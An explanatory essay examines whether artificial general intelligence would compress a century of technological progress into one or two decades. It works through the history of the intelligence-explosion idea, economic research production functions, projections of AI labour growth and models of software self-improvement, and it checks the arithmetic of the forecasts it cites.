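# Would artificial general intelligence compress a century of technological progress into a decade or two?

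## What the claim says and the concepts it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all human cognitive work, including research, at least as well as people can. Some researchers argue that AGI would make technology advance many times faster, so that changes that would otherwise take a century or more would happen within one or two decades. Many of them expect superintelligence to follow during the same period and speed up progress further. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human experts across nearly all cognitive tasks.

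### A century in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) illustrate the claim with a thought experiment in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. Between 1925 and 2025, physicists developed quantum theory and modern cosmology, and biologists found the structure of DNA. Engineers built jet aircraft, nuclear weapons, satellites, digital computers and the internet. Doctors gained penicillin and the contraceptive pill. Political changes included fascism, decolonisation, second-wave feminism and the spread of universal human rights.

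Suppose all of that had happened in the ten years after 1925. The first nonstop flight across the Pacific would have come in late 1925 and the first moon landing in mid-1929. The first test of an atomic bomb would have come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Second World War would have lasted seven months and the Cuban Missile Crisis 31 hours. President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum.

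If everything sped up equally, including people, the same history would just happen faster. The difficulty comes from the things that stay slow, such as human learning, deliberation and the calendars of political institutions. MacAskill and Moorhouse also describe the situation as one in which technology keeps its historical pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

They apply this to the next century, forecasting that the progress people would otherwise have seen by 2125 would arrive in ten years. They think this is more likely than not if developers keep scaling up AI and no collective agreement slows them down. They also expect progress to be uneven, with mathematics and computer science moving much faster than particle physics or drug development, where experiments are slow or expensive.

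### Arrival date and transition length

"Within a decade or two" can mean from today or from the arrival of AGI. The arrival date is the year in which developers reach AGI or some other named milestone, while the transition length is the time from AGI to technology that would otherwise have taken a century or more. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will probably match the combined research effort of humans within two decades, and that a century of progress would then take less than ten years. On those estimates, the decade of rapid progress could be nearly over by 2035, or it could begin in the 2040s.

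The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff treated the arrival of AGI and the length of the transition after it as separate questions in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). He thought that AI still lacked a general theory of problem solving and that finding one might take anywhere from 1 to 50 years, which put human-level machines between about 2000 and the 2050s. After the first such machine, he allowed ten years to build ten thousand copies, enough to match the world's computer scientists, and about eleven more for their combined capacity to grow at least a hundredfold. He therefore expected the transition to take about two decades, even though its start date was uncertain by half a century. Someone else might expect AGI in 2028 but a transition of forty years, because new drugs would still need trials and new factories would still need to be built.

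Surveys can also ask about the two separately. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart, Sandkühler and colleagues (2024) asked AI researchers to suppose that machines had already overtaken people at every task, and to estimate the chance that technological progress would then accelerate dramatically. The median answer was 20% within two years of that point and 80% within thirty years. Earlier rounds of the survey, going back to 2016, gave the same medians, although AI changed a great deal in between.

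An arrival date also depends on the definition of AGI, so two forecasters can give different years even if they agree about everything else. MacAskill and Moorhouse require a system to reach the 90th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, requires only that a system be about as capable as a human across a wide range of domains.

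### Where the idea comes from

The statistician I. J. Good supplied the basic argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The definition doesn't specify how fast this would happen. Each round might bring a smaller improvement than the last, or take longer, and the process would then gradually stop.

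Solomonoff put rates on it. Let *c* be the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, in units where the human community equals 1. Let *x* be the computing power that a dollar buys, and *R* the yearly spending on AI researchers. His two equations are

dc/dt = R·x  and  d(ln x)/dt = A·c

The first makes the community grow with spending and with cheaper computing. The second makes computing get cheaper in proportion to the size of the community. Solomonoff chose *A* so that a community of size 1 halves the cost every four years. Together they make *c* reach infinity after 4.6 years if *R* is 1, 11.1 years if *R* is 0.1, and 21.5 years if *R* is 0.01, so spending a hundred times less makes the transition less than five times longer.

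Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down near that point, and instead estimated that the scientific community would grow at least a hundredfold. A community that large, he wrote, would present people with the equivalent of relativity, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, fission power, lasers and computers in a single year. This assumes that a hundred times as many scientists make discoveries a hundred times as fast, which economists have since had reason to doubt.

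The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularized the term "singularity". John von Neumann had used it in the 1950s, but Vinge thought von Neumann was describing ordinary technical progress. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, reserved the term for the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, after which existing models of the world would no longer apply. His singularity is mainly a limit on prediction. He expected it between 2005 and 2030, with the change afterwards faster than any earlier technical revolution, perhaps taking months or days. Vinge also distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a mind of a better kind. He suggested that a dog's mind running at high speed might never reach a human insight. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, similarly separates a speed explosion from an intelligence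 explosion.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil saw the singularity as part of a much longer trend. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that the rate of technical progress doubles about every decade. A century of progress at the 2001 rate would then take only 25 years, and the twenty-first century would bring some 20,000 years of progress at that rate. He described the singularity as a rupture in human history, though it would look like one only to people with today's minds. In his account, growth rates stay finite throughout, and humans keep up by merging with their machines.

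Current writers mostly use "intelligence explosion" for something narrower. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, published *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026), by Alan Chan and colleagues, which defines it as compressing years of AI progress into months or less. This definition covers only progress in AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse use "technology explosion" for a lasting acceleration of technology in general. AI self-improvement also need not be sudden. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that Paul Christiano, then of the US government's AI Safety Institute, thought runaway self-improvement was possible but a slow ramp-up was more likely, with AI gradually becoming useful to AI research.

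### Kinds of growth

These authors had different growth curves in mind, which are easiest to tell apart by their doubling times. In the table, the first doubling takes twelve months for each kind of growth.

| Growth | Successive doubling times, in months | Time to grow about a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 12, 24, 48, 96 | about 1,000 years |
| Exponential | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
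| Doubly exponential | 12, 7, 5, 4 | about 3.5 years |
| Hyperbolic | 12, 6, 3, 1.5 | just under 2 years |

Linear growth adds the same amount each year, so every doubling takes twice as long as the one before. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor each year. In doubly exponential growth, the growth rate grows exponentially. Kurzweil saw this in computing. By his figures, speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by 2001.

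In hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took (half, in the table). Twelve months plus six plus three and so on adds up to 24 months, so infinitely many doublings fit into two years and the curve becomes vertical. In doubly exponential growth, the doubling times also shrink, but so slowly that their sum has no limit, so the curve never becomes vertical.

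In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) showed that changing only the source of research labour can turn exponential growth into hyperbolic growth. He assumed that computer speed *V* rises exponentially with the world's knowledge *W*, so that V = exp(W). If a constant number of people add to knowledge at a steady pace, then W = t and V = exp(t), which is ordinary exponential growth. If computers do the research instead, at a rate proportional to their speed, then dW/dt = V and V = 1/(1 − t), a hyperbola that reaches infinity at t = 1.

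The philosopher Toby Ord calls any growth that becomes infinite at a finite date "singular". In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), he doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. A hyperbola, which is singular, may still accurately describe part of the growth before some limit takes effect, just as an exponential describes the early spread of an animal population. Ord also shows that growth can be faster than exponential without being singular.

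A century of progress in a decade requires neither. If AI made research ten times faster and the speed then stayed at that level, a century's worth of progress would take ten years, with no change in the shape of the curve. Evidence against singular growth is therefore weak evidence against the claim.

### The research production function

To get from more researchers to faster progress, most of the recent arguments use one equation from the economics of growth:

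dA/dt = α · S^λ · A^(1−β)

*A* is the stock of ideas, or the level of technology. Economists usually measure it by total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital. *S* is research effort by people and AI, counted in human-researcher equivalents, and α is a constant. In the equation, the rate of new ideas depends on research effort and the existing stock of ideas.

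The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated work. At λ = 1, doubling research effort doubles the rate of new ideas. Below 1, the rate less than doubles, because researchers working at the same time repeat one another's results and get in one another's way. MacAskill and Moorhouse use 0.75, a value they take from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. At that value, a hundred times the effort speeds research up only about thirtyfold, and a tenfold speed-up takes about 21 times the effort.

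The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder ideas get to find as they accumulate. If β were zero, a fixed number of researchers would keep technology growing at a constant percentage rate. When β is above zero, that rate falls as ideas accumulate. If β is 2.4, the value that goes with a λ of 0.75, doubling the level of technology cuts the rate to less than a fifth of what it was. Bloom and colleagues found this kind of pattern in the historical record. Between 1930 and 2020, the effective number of researchers rose about twentyfold, while technology advanced at a roughly constant rate. That record fits badly with Kurzweil's doubling of progress every decade, at least if productivity is the right measure of progress.

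Steady growth requires S^λ and A^β to rise at the same rate, so technology grows at λ/β times the growth rate of research effort. MacAskill and Moorhouse put past growth in effort at 4% a year, which gives 0.75 × 4% / 2.4, or 1.25% a year for technology. At that rate, a century of progress multiplies productivity by about 3.5. Achieving the same increase in ten years would take growth of about 13% a year, and achieving it in twenty would take a little over 6%.

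Historical data constrain the ratio of λ to β better than they constrain either one. If λ is 1 instead of 0.75, Bloom and colleagues' estimate of β rises from 2.4 to 3.1, and the ratio hardly changes. The choice of λ makes little difference when research effort grows slowly and steadily, but it matters a good deal when effort jumps suddenly. A hundredfold jump initially speeds research up a hundredfold if λ is 1, but about thirtyfold if λ is 0.75. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite work by the economists Ekerdt and Wu, who argue that about half of the apparent duplication comes from a fall in researchers' average ability as the profession grew. Copies of an AI system would not get less able as their number rose, so λ for AI may be closer to 1.

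The equation has no term for laboratories, computer chips or the time experiments take, and much of the disagreement over the claim is about how much those omissions matter. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI would add enough research effort to fit a century of progress into a decade, even if AI itself improved more slowly than it does now. Chan and colleagues at GovAI are among those who think that AI improving AI could make the change faster still, since each generation of systems would help to build a better one. Others expect bottlenecks to keep change slow, because even a vast supply of AI thinking would do little to shorten a drug trial or the construction of a power station.

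## The case from a surge in research effort

The simpler of the two main arguments requires AI that can replace human researchers and enough computing power to run many copies of it, but it doesn't require AI to improve itself. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that the number of human researchers grows by at most 4% a year and can't outgrow the human population forever. They estimate that the cognitive labour AI supplies grows about 25-fold a year. Once AI does a large share of research, total research effort will grow at close to that rate, and technology should advance much faster.

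The surge in research effort could come suddenly. Suppose AI does one ten-thousandth as much research as people do. A 25-fold increase over the next year would add about 0.25 per cent to the world's research effort, which hardly anyone would notice. After two more years of growth at the same rate, AI would be doing more research than people.

### Where the 25-fold figure comes from

The figure combines two trends. The computing power developers have for running models grows about 2.5-fold a year, and the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year. When OpenAI released GPT-3.5 in late 2022, it charged $20 per million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). By early 2025, a faster model with a better score on a broad knowledge test cost $0.04 per million. If developers put all of these gains into running more copies, the "AI population" would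 grow 25-fold a year.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also support the tenfold figure with data on training. The computing power used in notable frontier training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, while better algorithms have cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of three a year. Together, these raise "effective training compute", the computing power that older algorithms would have needed to get the same result, more than tenfold a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that each doubling of effective training compute lets developers halve the cost of running a model of a given ability.

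That rule is rough. They also work through an alternative in a footnote, where running costs halve only when effective training compute quadruples. A tenfold gain in training would then cut running costs to a little under a third, and the AI population would grow about eightfold a year.

In other ways 25-fold may be too low. It leaves out improvements that developers make after the main training run, such as better prompting and tool use. Anthropic informally estimated that these add another threefold gain a year, which would bring the total to 75-fold. The figure also assumes that developers use every gain to run more copies, though fewer but smarter systems might achieve more.

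MacAskill and Moorhouse say that AI labour is growing 600 times faster than human research labour. They get this by dividing a yearly increase of 2,400% by one of 4%. But AI labour doubles about every two and a half months and human research labour about every 18 years, so measured by doubling time, AI labour grows only roughly 80 times as fast.

### The decade after AI matches people

MacAskill and Moorhouse define AI's parity with human research as the point when AI contributes as much as doubling the number of human researchers would. They then consider two scenarios for the ten years after that point.

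| Growth per year after parity | Conservative case | Aggressive case |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for training | none | 2x |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 2.5x | 5x |
| Computing power for running models | 2x | 2.5x |
| AI research effort | 5x | 25x |
| Total increase in ten years | about ten million-fold | about a hundred trillion-fold |

In the conservative case, parity arrives just as training runs hit the limits of the electricity supply and stop growing. Efficiency and the computing power for running models keep increasing, but about 30% more slowly than now. Unlike the aggressive case, the conservative case doesn't include a software feedback loop, in which AI improves AI algorithms.

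When they put the conservative case into the research production function, with λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4, productivity rises about 50-fold in ten years. At the present rate, that much progress would take more than 300 years. (At one point they call the conservative increase "ten billion-fold", but fivefold growth for ten years comes to just under ten million, and the 300 years rest on that.)

They calculate that achieving a century of progress in a decade would take at least a 600-fold increase in research effort. They round this up to 1,000, then multiply by ten because experiments and equipment won't keep pace with thinking. The resulting 10,000-fold increase is a thousandth of the increase in the conservative case.

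They also write that research effort would grow far faster than before even if AI progress slowed by a factor of 100. That is true, since it would grow by about 24% a year instead of 4%. But fitting a century of progress into a decade takes growth of around 100% a year. With 24% growth from the point of parity, the production function gives about 27 years of progress in ten.

### How much effort a century in a decade would take

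A simple calculation shows where these requirements come from. It is an illustration and leaves out everything except research effort.

At 4% a year, research effort rises about 50-fold in a century. Suppose that this rise would have been enough to produce the century's discoveries. To make the same discoveries in ten years, the world still needs the 50-fold rise, because the last ones are as hard to make as they would have been after a hundred years. It must also work ten times faster all the way through. Because researchers duplicate one another's work, a tenfold speed-up takes 10^(1/λ) times the effort:

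total increase in effort = 50 × 10^(1/λ)

| λ | Effort for a tenfold speed-up | Total increase | Growth per year over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10x | 500x | 1.9x |
| 0.75 | 21.5x | about 1,100x | 2.0x |
| 0.5 | 100x | 5,000x | 2.3x |

The conservative case supplies 2,000 times the largest of these totals. The middle row is higher than MacAskill and Moorhouse's 600 because they let effort grow by 40% a year for ten years, which multiplies it by only 29, whereas growth of 4% a year for a hundred years multiplies it by 50. Their more exact numerical estimate of about one doubling a year agrees with the table.

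The calculation assumes that effort jumps to the higher level at the start of the decade. In practice, effort would have to climb there from parity, which would take 1 to 2.5 years at fivefold growth, depending on λ.

The formula also shows how bad duplication would have to be for the argument to fail. A ten-million-fold increase in research effort stops being enough when λ falls below about 0.19. If effort starts at parity and climbs smoothly, the threshold is nearer 0.25. At 0.25, ten times as many researchers would make discoveries less than twice as fast. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite earlier work by economists Charles Jones and John Williams as some evidence that λ is above 0.5.

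### Why harder ideas don't defeat the argument

Sceptics often point out that research has become less productive. The best-known evidence is the 2020 paper by Bloom and colleagues, which is also the source of the values of λ and β. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the pay of a skilled worker, and found that each researcher was adding less and less to growth.

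Bloom and colleagues' clearest case is computer chips. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years for decades, a pattern called Moore's law, but by the 2010s each doubling took more than 18 times as much research as in the early 1970s. They found similar declines in research productivity across other industries, products and firms.

This means a century of progress requires far more research effort, which the calculation already includes as the 50-fold rise. The chip industry took about four decades to increase its research effort 18-fold. At the fivefold yearly growth of the conservative case, the same increase would take less than two years. Falling productivity is a bigger problem for a world without AI, where the supply of researchers can't keep growing at 4% once the population levels off.

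Another objection is that research effort may never have been the constraint on growth. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, examined four decades of data on firms' research spending, patents and growth. Patents per unit of research input rose, and firms that patented more still became more productive at about the same rate as before. The decline was in the part of firms' growth that patents don't explain.

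*AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank, concludes that millions of AI researchers might not bring a productivity boom. It suggests the real constraints may include the slower spread of ideas from leading firms to the rest, an ageing population and regulation that protects incumbents.

How much this weakens the argument depends on how those constraints work. If they take a percentage point or two off annual growth regardless of how much research is done, they matter little compared with the 13% a year needed to fit a century of progress into a decade. If they limit the share of new ideas that ever reaches most firms, they could hold back the economy even while laboratories advance quickly. Patents are also a loose measure of ideas, since firms can file more of them without inventing more.

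If ideas aren't getting harder to find, as Fort and colleagues' results suggest, extra researchers should produce more inventions than Bloom and colleagues' figures imply. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that institutions and culture also affect progress, but argue that more researchers produce more research, all else being equal. Their evidence includes a study of how German Jewish émigrés affected invention in the United States.

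The size of the extrapolation is harder to defend. Bloom and colleagues measured a twentyfold rise in research effort over ninety years. The conservative case applies the same equation to a ten-million-fold rise over ten years, although nobody has observed what happens to research at anything like that scale.

### The inputs in late 2026

The trends behind the 25-fold estimate have continued since early 2025, and some have sped up. Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year over the past five years. Their paper for the research group Epoch AI, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, is based on the cheapest way to reach given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science at about 30 cents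 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

Other estimates differ widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the fall in cost at five- to tenfold a year, and cites earlier work that found 3.2-fold on one set of competition mathematics problems and 24.5-fold on another. It also finds that the cost of running the best available models has risen. The first AI system able to replace a researcher may therefore be expensive to run, in which case large numbers of cheap copies would come later.

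Roodman and Bye found that the price of a given level of performance falls fastest when that level is new, at 75-fold a year, and that the fall slows to 4.7-fold a year after two years. The slower rate matters more here because the conservative case depends on the cost of a fixed level of performance, that of a human researcher, over a whole decade. Even at 4.7-fold a year, the number of copies that a constant budget could pay for would grow about five million-fold in ten years, which is close to the conservative case. Nobody knows whether costs would keep falling at that rate for so long. Prices can also fall because companies compete or sell at a loss, and Roodman and Bye warn that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in the market.

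Hardware has also grown quickly. Training compute for frontier language models has risen about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, slightly faster than the 4.5-fold in the 2025 argument. The total computing capacity of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Raw computing speed understates the recent gains, because running an AI agent also depends on memory and on how fast chips exchange data. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when these factors are included.

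Multiplying 13 by 4.6 to get growth of 60-fold a year would count some progress twice, because better chips both lower the cost of a benchmark score and raise the capacity to run agents. The newer data still suggest that 25-fold was a reasonable estimate, at least for the amount of AI labour.

*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) calculates that the chips due to be made from 2025 through 2027 could run enough top-tier agents to match the working hours of 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. Even at the low end of that range, a tenth of the agents would work more hours than all of the world's human researchers, who number about ten million.

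Research would have to compete with other uses for chips, however. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that research gets a constant share of the computing power used to run models. But Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. If research's share fell, research effort would grow more slowly, though the share would have to fall very far to use up a surplus of several thousandfold.

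The quality of AI's work is a more serious shortfall. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 the organisation tried six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its staff's work. None met the standard it expects of an employee. Hours of AI labour are therefore a poor measure of research effort today, and the 25-fold growth rate will describe research effort only once AI can do the work.

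### Whether copies count as researchers

The 25-fold estimate assumes that doubling the number of copies doubles research effort. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this reasonable but say there is room for disagreement. Human researchers differ in training, interests and temperament, so a new one often tries something that the others wouldn't. A million copies of one model may have the same ideas and overlook the same mistakes. On the other hand, human recruits seem to have become less able as their number grew, which doesn't happen with copies.

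MacAskill and Moorhouse mainly reply that developers don't have to use computing power to run more copies. They can build a more capable model, or let each copy think for longer. To illustrate the value of ability, they cite a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat tens of thousands of people who voted on each move, with four world-class players suggesting options. The example helps their case if AI keeps getting smarter after it reaches human level, but it counts against simply adding copies, because the weaker players lost despite their numbers.

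Another worry is that research might become harder to divide up as the workforce grows. The production function has a constant λ, so each tenfold increase in effort speeds research up by the same factor, however many researchers there already are. But a growing AI workforce might first take on the tasks it can do in parallel, until almost everything left has to wait for an earlier result.

MacAskill and Moorhouse examine this in a footnote they credit to the economist Phil Trammell. They replace the production function with one in which the growth rate of technology rises with the logarithm of research effort, so each tenfold increase in effort adds the same number of percentage points to growth. A ten-million-fold increase then raises growth from 1.5% to 19.6% a year. They concede that with this formula the case "no longer seems clear".

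The result is somewhat weaker than the final growth rate suggests. If effort grows at a steady pace, growth climbs from 1.5% to 19.6% and averages about 10.5% over the decade. That amounts to about 70 years of progress at the initial rate, and the formula leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas, which would lower the total further. A very large surplus of researchers is therefore enough only if research can still be divided into parallel tasks at scales that no one has tested.

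### If people still have to choose the questions

Benchmarks usually set a well-defined problem and give quick feedback. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that researchers also have to decide which problems are worth pursuing, coordinate with other teams and wait days for experiments to finish. Choosing problems may be the last part of the job that AI learns. An October 2026 Epoch AI article says that AI cannot yet automate AI research, but will claim that it can.

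Suppose AI could do every research task except choosing the questions, which now takes 5% of researchers' time. People could then spend all their time choosing questions, and research effort could rise 20-fold. With λ at 0.75, progress would at first be more than nine times as fast as now. After that, effort could grow only as fast as the number of human researchers, while ideas kept getting harder to find. The production function then gives a little under 50 years of progress in the decade. Even if choosing questions took just 1% of researchers' time, the total would be about 80 years.

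An AI that could choose its own questions but chose badly would weaken the case much less, because it could make up for this by trying more of them. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that where results are easy to check, a system can make many attempts and keep the best. Needing a hundred attempts for every one a good scientist makes would cut an AI's effective research effort by a factor of 100, but the conservative case would still hold after a reduction that large. Making many attempts works well in mathematics or programming, but badly where each attempt takes a year in a laboratory.

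MacAskill and Moorhouse see no reason in principle why AI should remain worse than people at insight or intuition. They point out that developers could train AI specifically for research, over the equivalent of many human lifetimes, whereas evolution didn't shape human brains for science. AI also doesn't need a human researcher's mix of skills to be useful. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, and MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that experimental methods would have needed 300 billion hours of research to match a year of AlphaFold's output. People chose that problem, though, and AlphaFold's predictions don't fully explain how a protein behaves.

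They define parity to cover almost all the cognitive work of research, including choosing what to study, so an AI that could carry out projects but couldn't choose them wouldn't have reached it. If that weakness lasts, it would mainly delay parity. Research would still speed up in the meantime, but by less, because human judgement would limit it.

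## The case from AI that improves AI

The supply of human researchers may stop limiting progress in AI sooner than in biology or physics. Chan and colleagues at GovAI think companies may automate AI research before most other work because it happens on computers, its results are often easy to score, and the companies have records of how their own staff do it. AI would then do the research that makes the next AI better and cheaper, which could make the surge in research effort larger and concentrate much of it into months.

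Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson set out the argument in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They ask whether better software alone could make AI progress faster and faster if the stock of computer hardware stayed fixed. Software here means everything except the chips, including training algorithms, data and the tools built around a model.

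The model holds the amount of hardware constant because chip factories take years to build. An intelligence explosion that needed new factories would start slowly, but one that ran on existing chips could be over before a new factory opened. In practice the stock of chips would keep growing, which makes acceleration more likely than in the model.

### Round the loop

The software loop closes once AI can do every task in AI research, from choosing questions to testing the answers. Training a frontier model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so the chips that trained it can then run many copies. In early 2025, Eth and Davidson estimated that the number was probably in the hundreds of thousands and expected it to reach many millions within a few years.

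GovAI roughly estimates that in 2026 OpenAI has enough computing power to run the equivalent of 20 million AI researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ. That computing power can generate about ten trillion tokens a day. On a test of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which is roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the daily total by 500,000 gives 20 million, and allowing for an error of a factor of ten either way gives a range of 2 million to 200 million.

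This assumes that an AI as good as an expert would need no more computing power to run than today's models. Eth and Davidson allow that the first such AI might have to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, in which case ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people.

Suppose these AI researchers find an algorithm that does the same work with half the computing power. The same chips can then run twice as many researchers, all looking for the next improvement. The developer can put each improved version to work almost immediately.

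Technologies have helped improve themselves before. Better chips have long run better chip-design software, for example, but people still did most of the work on each generation, so the number of people limited the effect. Full automation would remove that limit. Chan and colleagues calculate that even the current pace of efficiency gains would then multiply the automated workforce a hundredfold within months or years. The number of US researchers took seven decades to grow that much.

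### Speeding up or fizzling out

Each improvement also makes the next one harder to find. Eth and Davidson use a toy model to show how the two effects compete. In it, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double efficiency, so the same hardware can then run two researchers. The table extends the example under two assumptions about how many papers each further doubling takes.

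| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers needed if they triple each time | Months taken | Papers needed if they rise by half each time | Months taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

If the number of papers needed triples with each doubling, the difficulty grows faster than the workforce and progress keeps slowing. If the number exactly doubles, every doubling takes two months and growth is exponential. If it rises by only half, each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before, and the total time stays under eight months however many doublings there are.

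The returns ratio, *r*, expresses this as the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. In the toy model, *r* is about 0.6 when the papers triple and 1.7 when they rise by half, with the boundary at 1.

Software progress can be fast even if each doubling takes longer than the last. Eth and Davidson guess that the arrival of so many AI researchers would cut the doubling time of software efficiency from about six months to a month or two. If the first doubling takes one month and *r* is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would improve about thirtyfold in a little under a year, which they think is roughly as fast as AI improves now from software and growing hardware combined. If *r* is 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 8 and 5 days.

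### The condition for acceleration

The same threshold follows from the research production function:

dA/dt = α · S^λ · A^(1−β)

Here *A* is the efficiency of AI software, meaning the amount of AI research labour that a unit of computing power supplies. If AI does all the research, then research effort is computing power times efficiency, S = C·A. Substituting this gives

dA/dt = α · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

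With hardware fixed, α · C^λ is a constant, so efficiency now grows as a power of itself. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate:

(1/A) · dA/dt = constant × A^(λ−β)

As efficiency rises, the larger workforce raises the growth rate by an amount that depends on λ, while the growing difficulty of finding ideas lowers it by an amount that depends on β. Growth therefore speeds up when λ is greater than β, or equivalently, when *r* = λ/β is above 1.

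The notation varies between papers. Ord writes *r* for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.3, the returns ratio is 2 but Ord's *r* is 1.3. The two measures are easy to confuse because both have a threshold of 1.

For technology in general, the feedback would clearly fizzle. MacAskill and Moorhouse's calculations use a λ of 0.75 and a β of 2.4, which gives a returns ratio of about 0.3. The argument works only if AI software is far easier to improve than the average technology. Most estimates of the ratio for AI software are above 1, though their margins of error often extend below it.

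### Two worked cases

Algorithmic efficiency has recently roughly tripled each year. Both cases in the table start at that pace, a growth rate of ln 3, or 1.1 a year. In the model, efficiency diverges (reaches infinity) after 1/(1.1 × (λ − β)) years. The values of λ and β are illustrative.

| | λ = 0.5, β = 0.4 | λ = 0.6, β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Returns ratio | 1.25 | 2 |
| First doubling | about 7 months | about 7 months |
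| Each later doubling | 7% shorter | 19% shorter |
| Efficiency gain after two years | 12-fold | 36-fold |
| Growth ten times as fast | after 8.2 years | after 2.7 years |
| Divergence | after 9.1 years | after 3.0 years |

If software progress held steady at threefold a year, the gain after two years would be ninefold. In the slower case it is twelvefold, a difference small enough that ordinary measurement error could easily hide the acceleration.

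The slower case also needs much more room for improvement. Its growth rate reaches ten times the initial rate only after efficiency has risen ten-billion-fold, compared with about 2,000-fold in the faster case. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate that software might improve about a trillionfold before it reaches physical limits. They assume that the first AI to match top human experts would learn 100,000 times less efficiently than a person does, and that software could eventually become ten million times more efficient than the human brain. They stress that the ten-million figure is very uncertain. If the room for improvement were a thousand times smaller than they estimate, the slower case would never reach a tenfold speed-up, even though its returns ratio starts above 1.

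The returns ratio also doesn't determine how quickly growth accelerates, because that depends on the difference between λ and β. When λ is 1 and β is 0.8, the ratio is 1.25, as in the slower case, but the model diverges after about four and a half years instead of nine.

The starting speed matters just as much. If automating the research immediately made progress four times faster, each time in the table would be a quarter as long. The slower case would then diverge after a little over two years and the faster one after nine months.

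In a still faster case from GovAI, Chan and colleagues average the estimates for three areas of AI research, which gives 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, and start with a doubling time of 4.5 months. Each doubling then takes 76% as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times faster than at the start, and a year of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks.

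But a λ of 1.40 is hard to accept because it implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of discovery. Lowering λ to 1 while keeping the same returns ratio lengthens the 17 months to just under two years.

### Why nobody expects infinity

The equation leaves out anything that would stop efficiency from growing. Researchers have to solve some problems in sequence, and hardware speed is limited. The returns ratio must also fall eventually, because research can't improve software that has reached its physical limit.

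Growth could still follow a hyperbola until then. Ord expects a hyperbola to stop fitting sooner than an exponential would, but capabilities could improve enormously in that short time. The most important question is how far software can improve before growth stops following the hyperbola.

Eth and Davidson see no good reason to think the limit lies just above human level. People are probably only the first animals intelligent enough to do science, and they vary widely in ability. The first AI able to do all AI research would probably also have needed far more computing power to train than a human brain uses while growing up, which leaves room for more efficient learning.

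Davidson and colleagues think effective training compute might at most come to double every day or so, about a hundred times faster than it does now. They don't rule this out because some improvements made after training take only a day to test.

### More researchers or better ones

In these equations, better software increases the number of AI researchers but not their ability. Ord therefore calls the result a "labour explosion" and points out that there is still no model of an explosion in intelligence. He treats the equations as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making AI smarter and would presumably do so whenever that was more useful.

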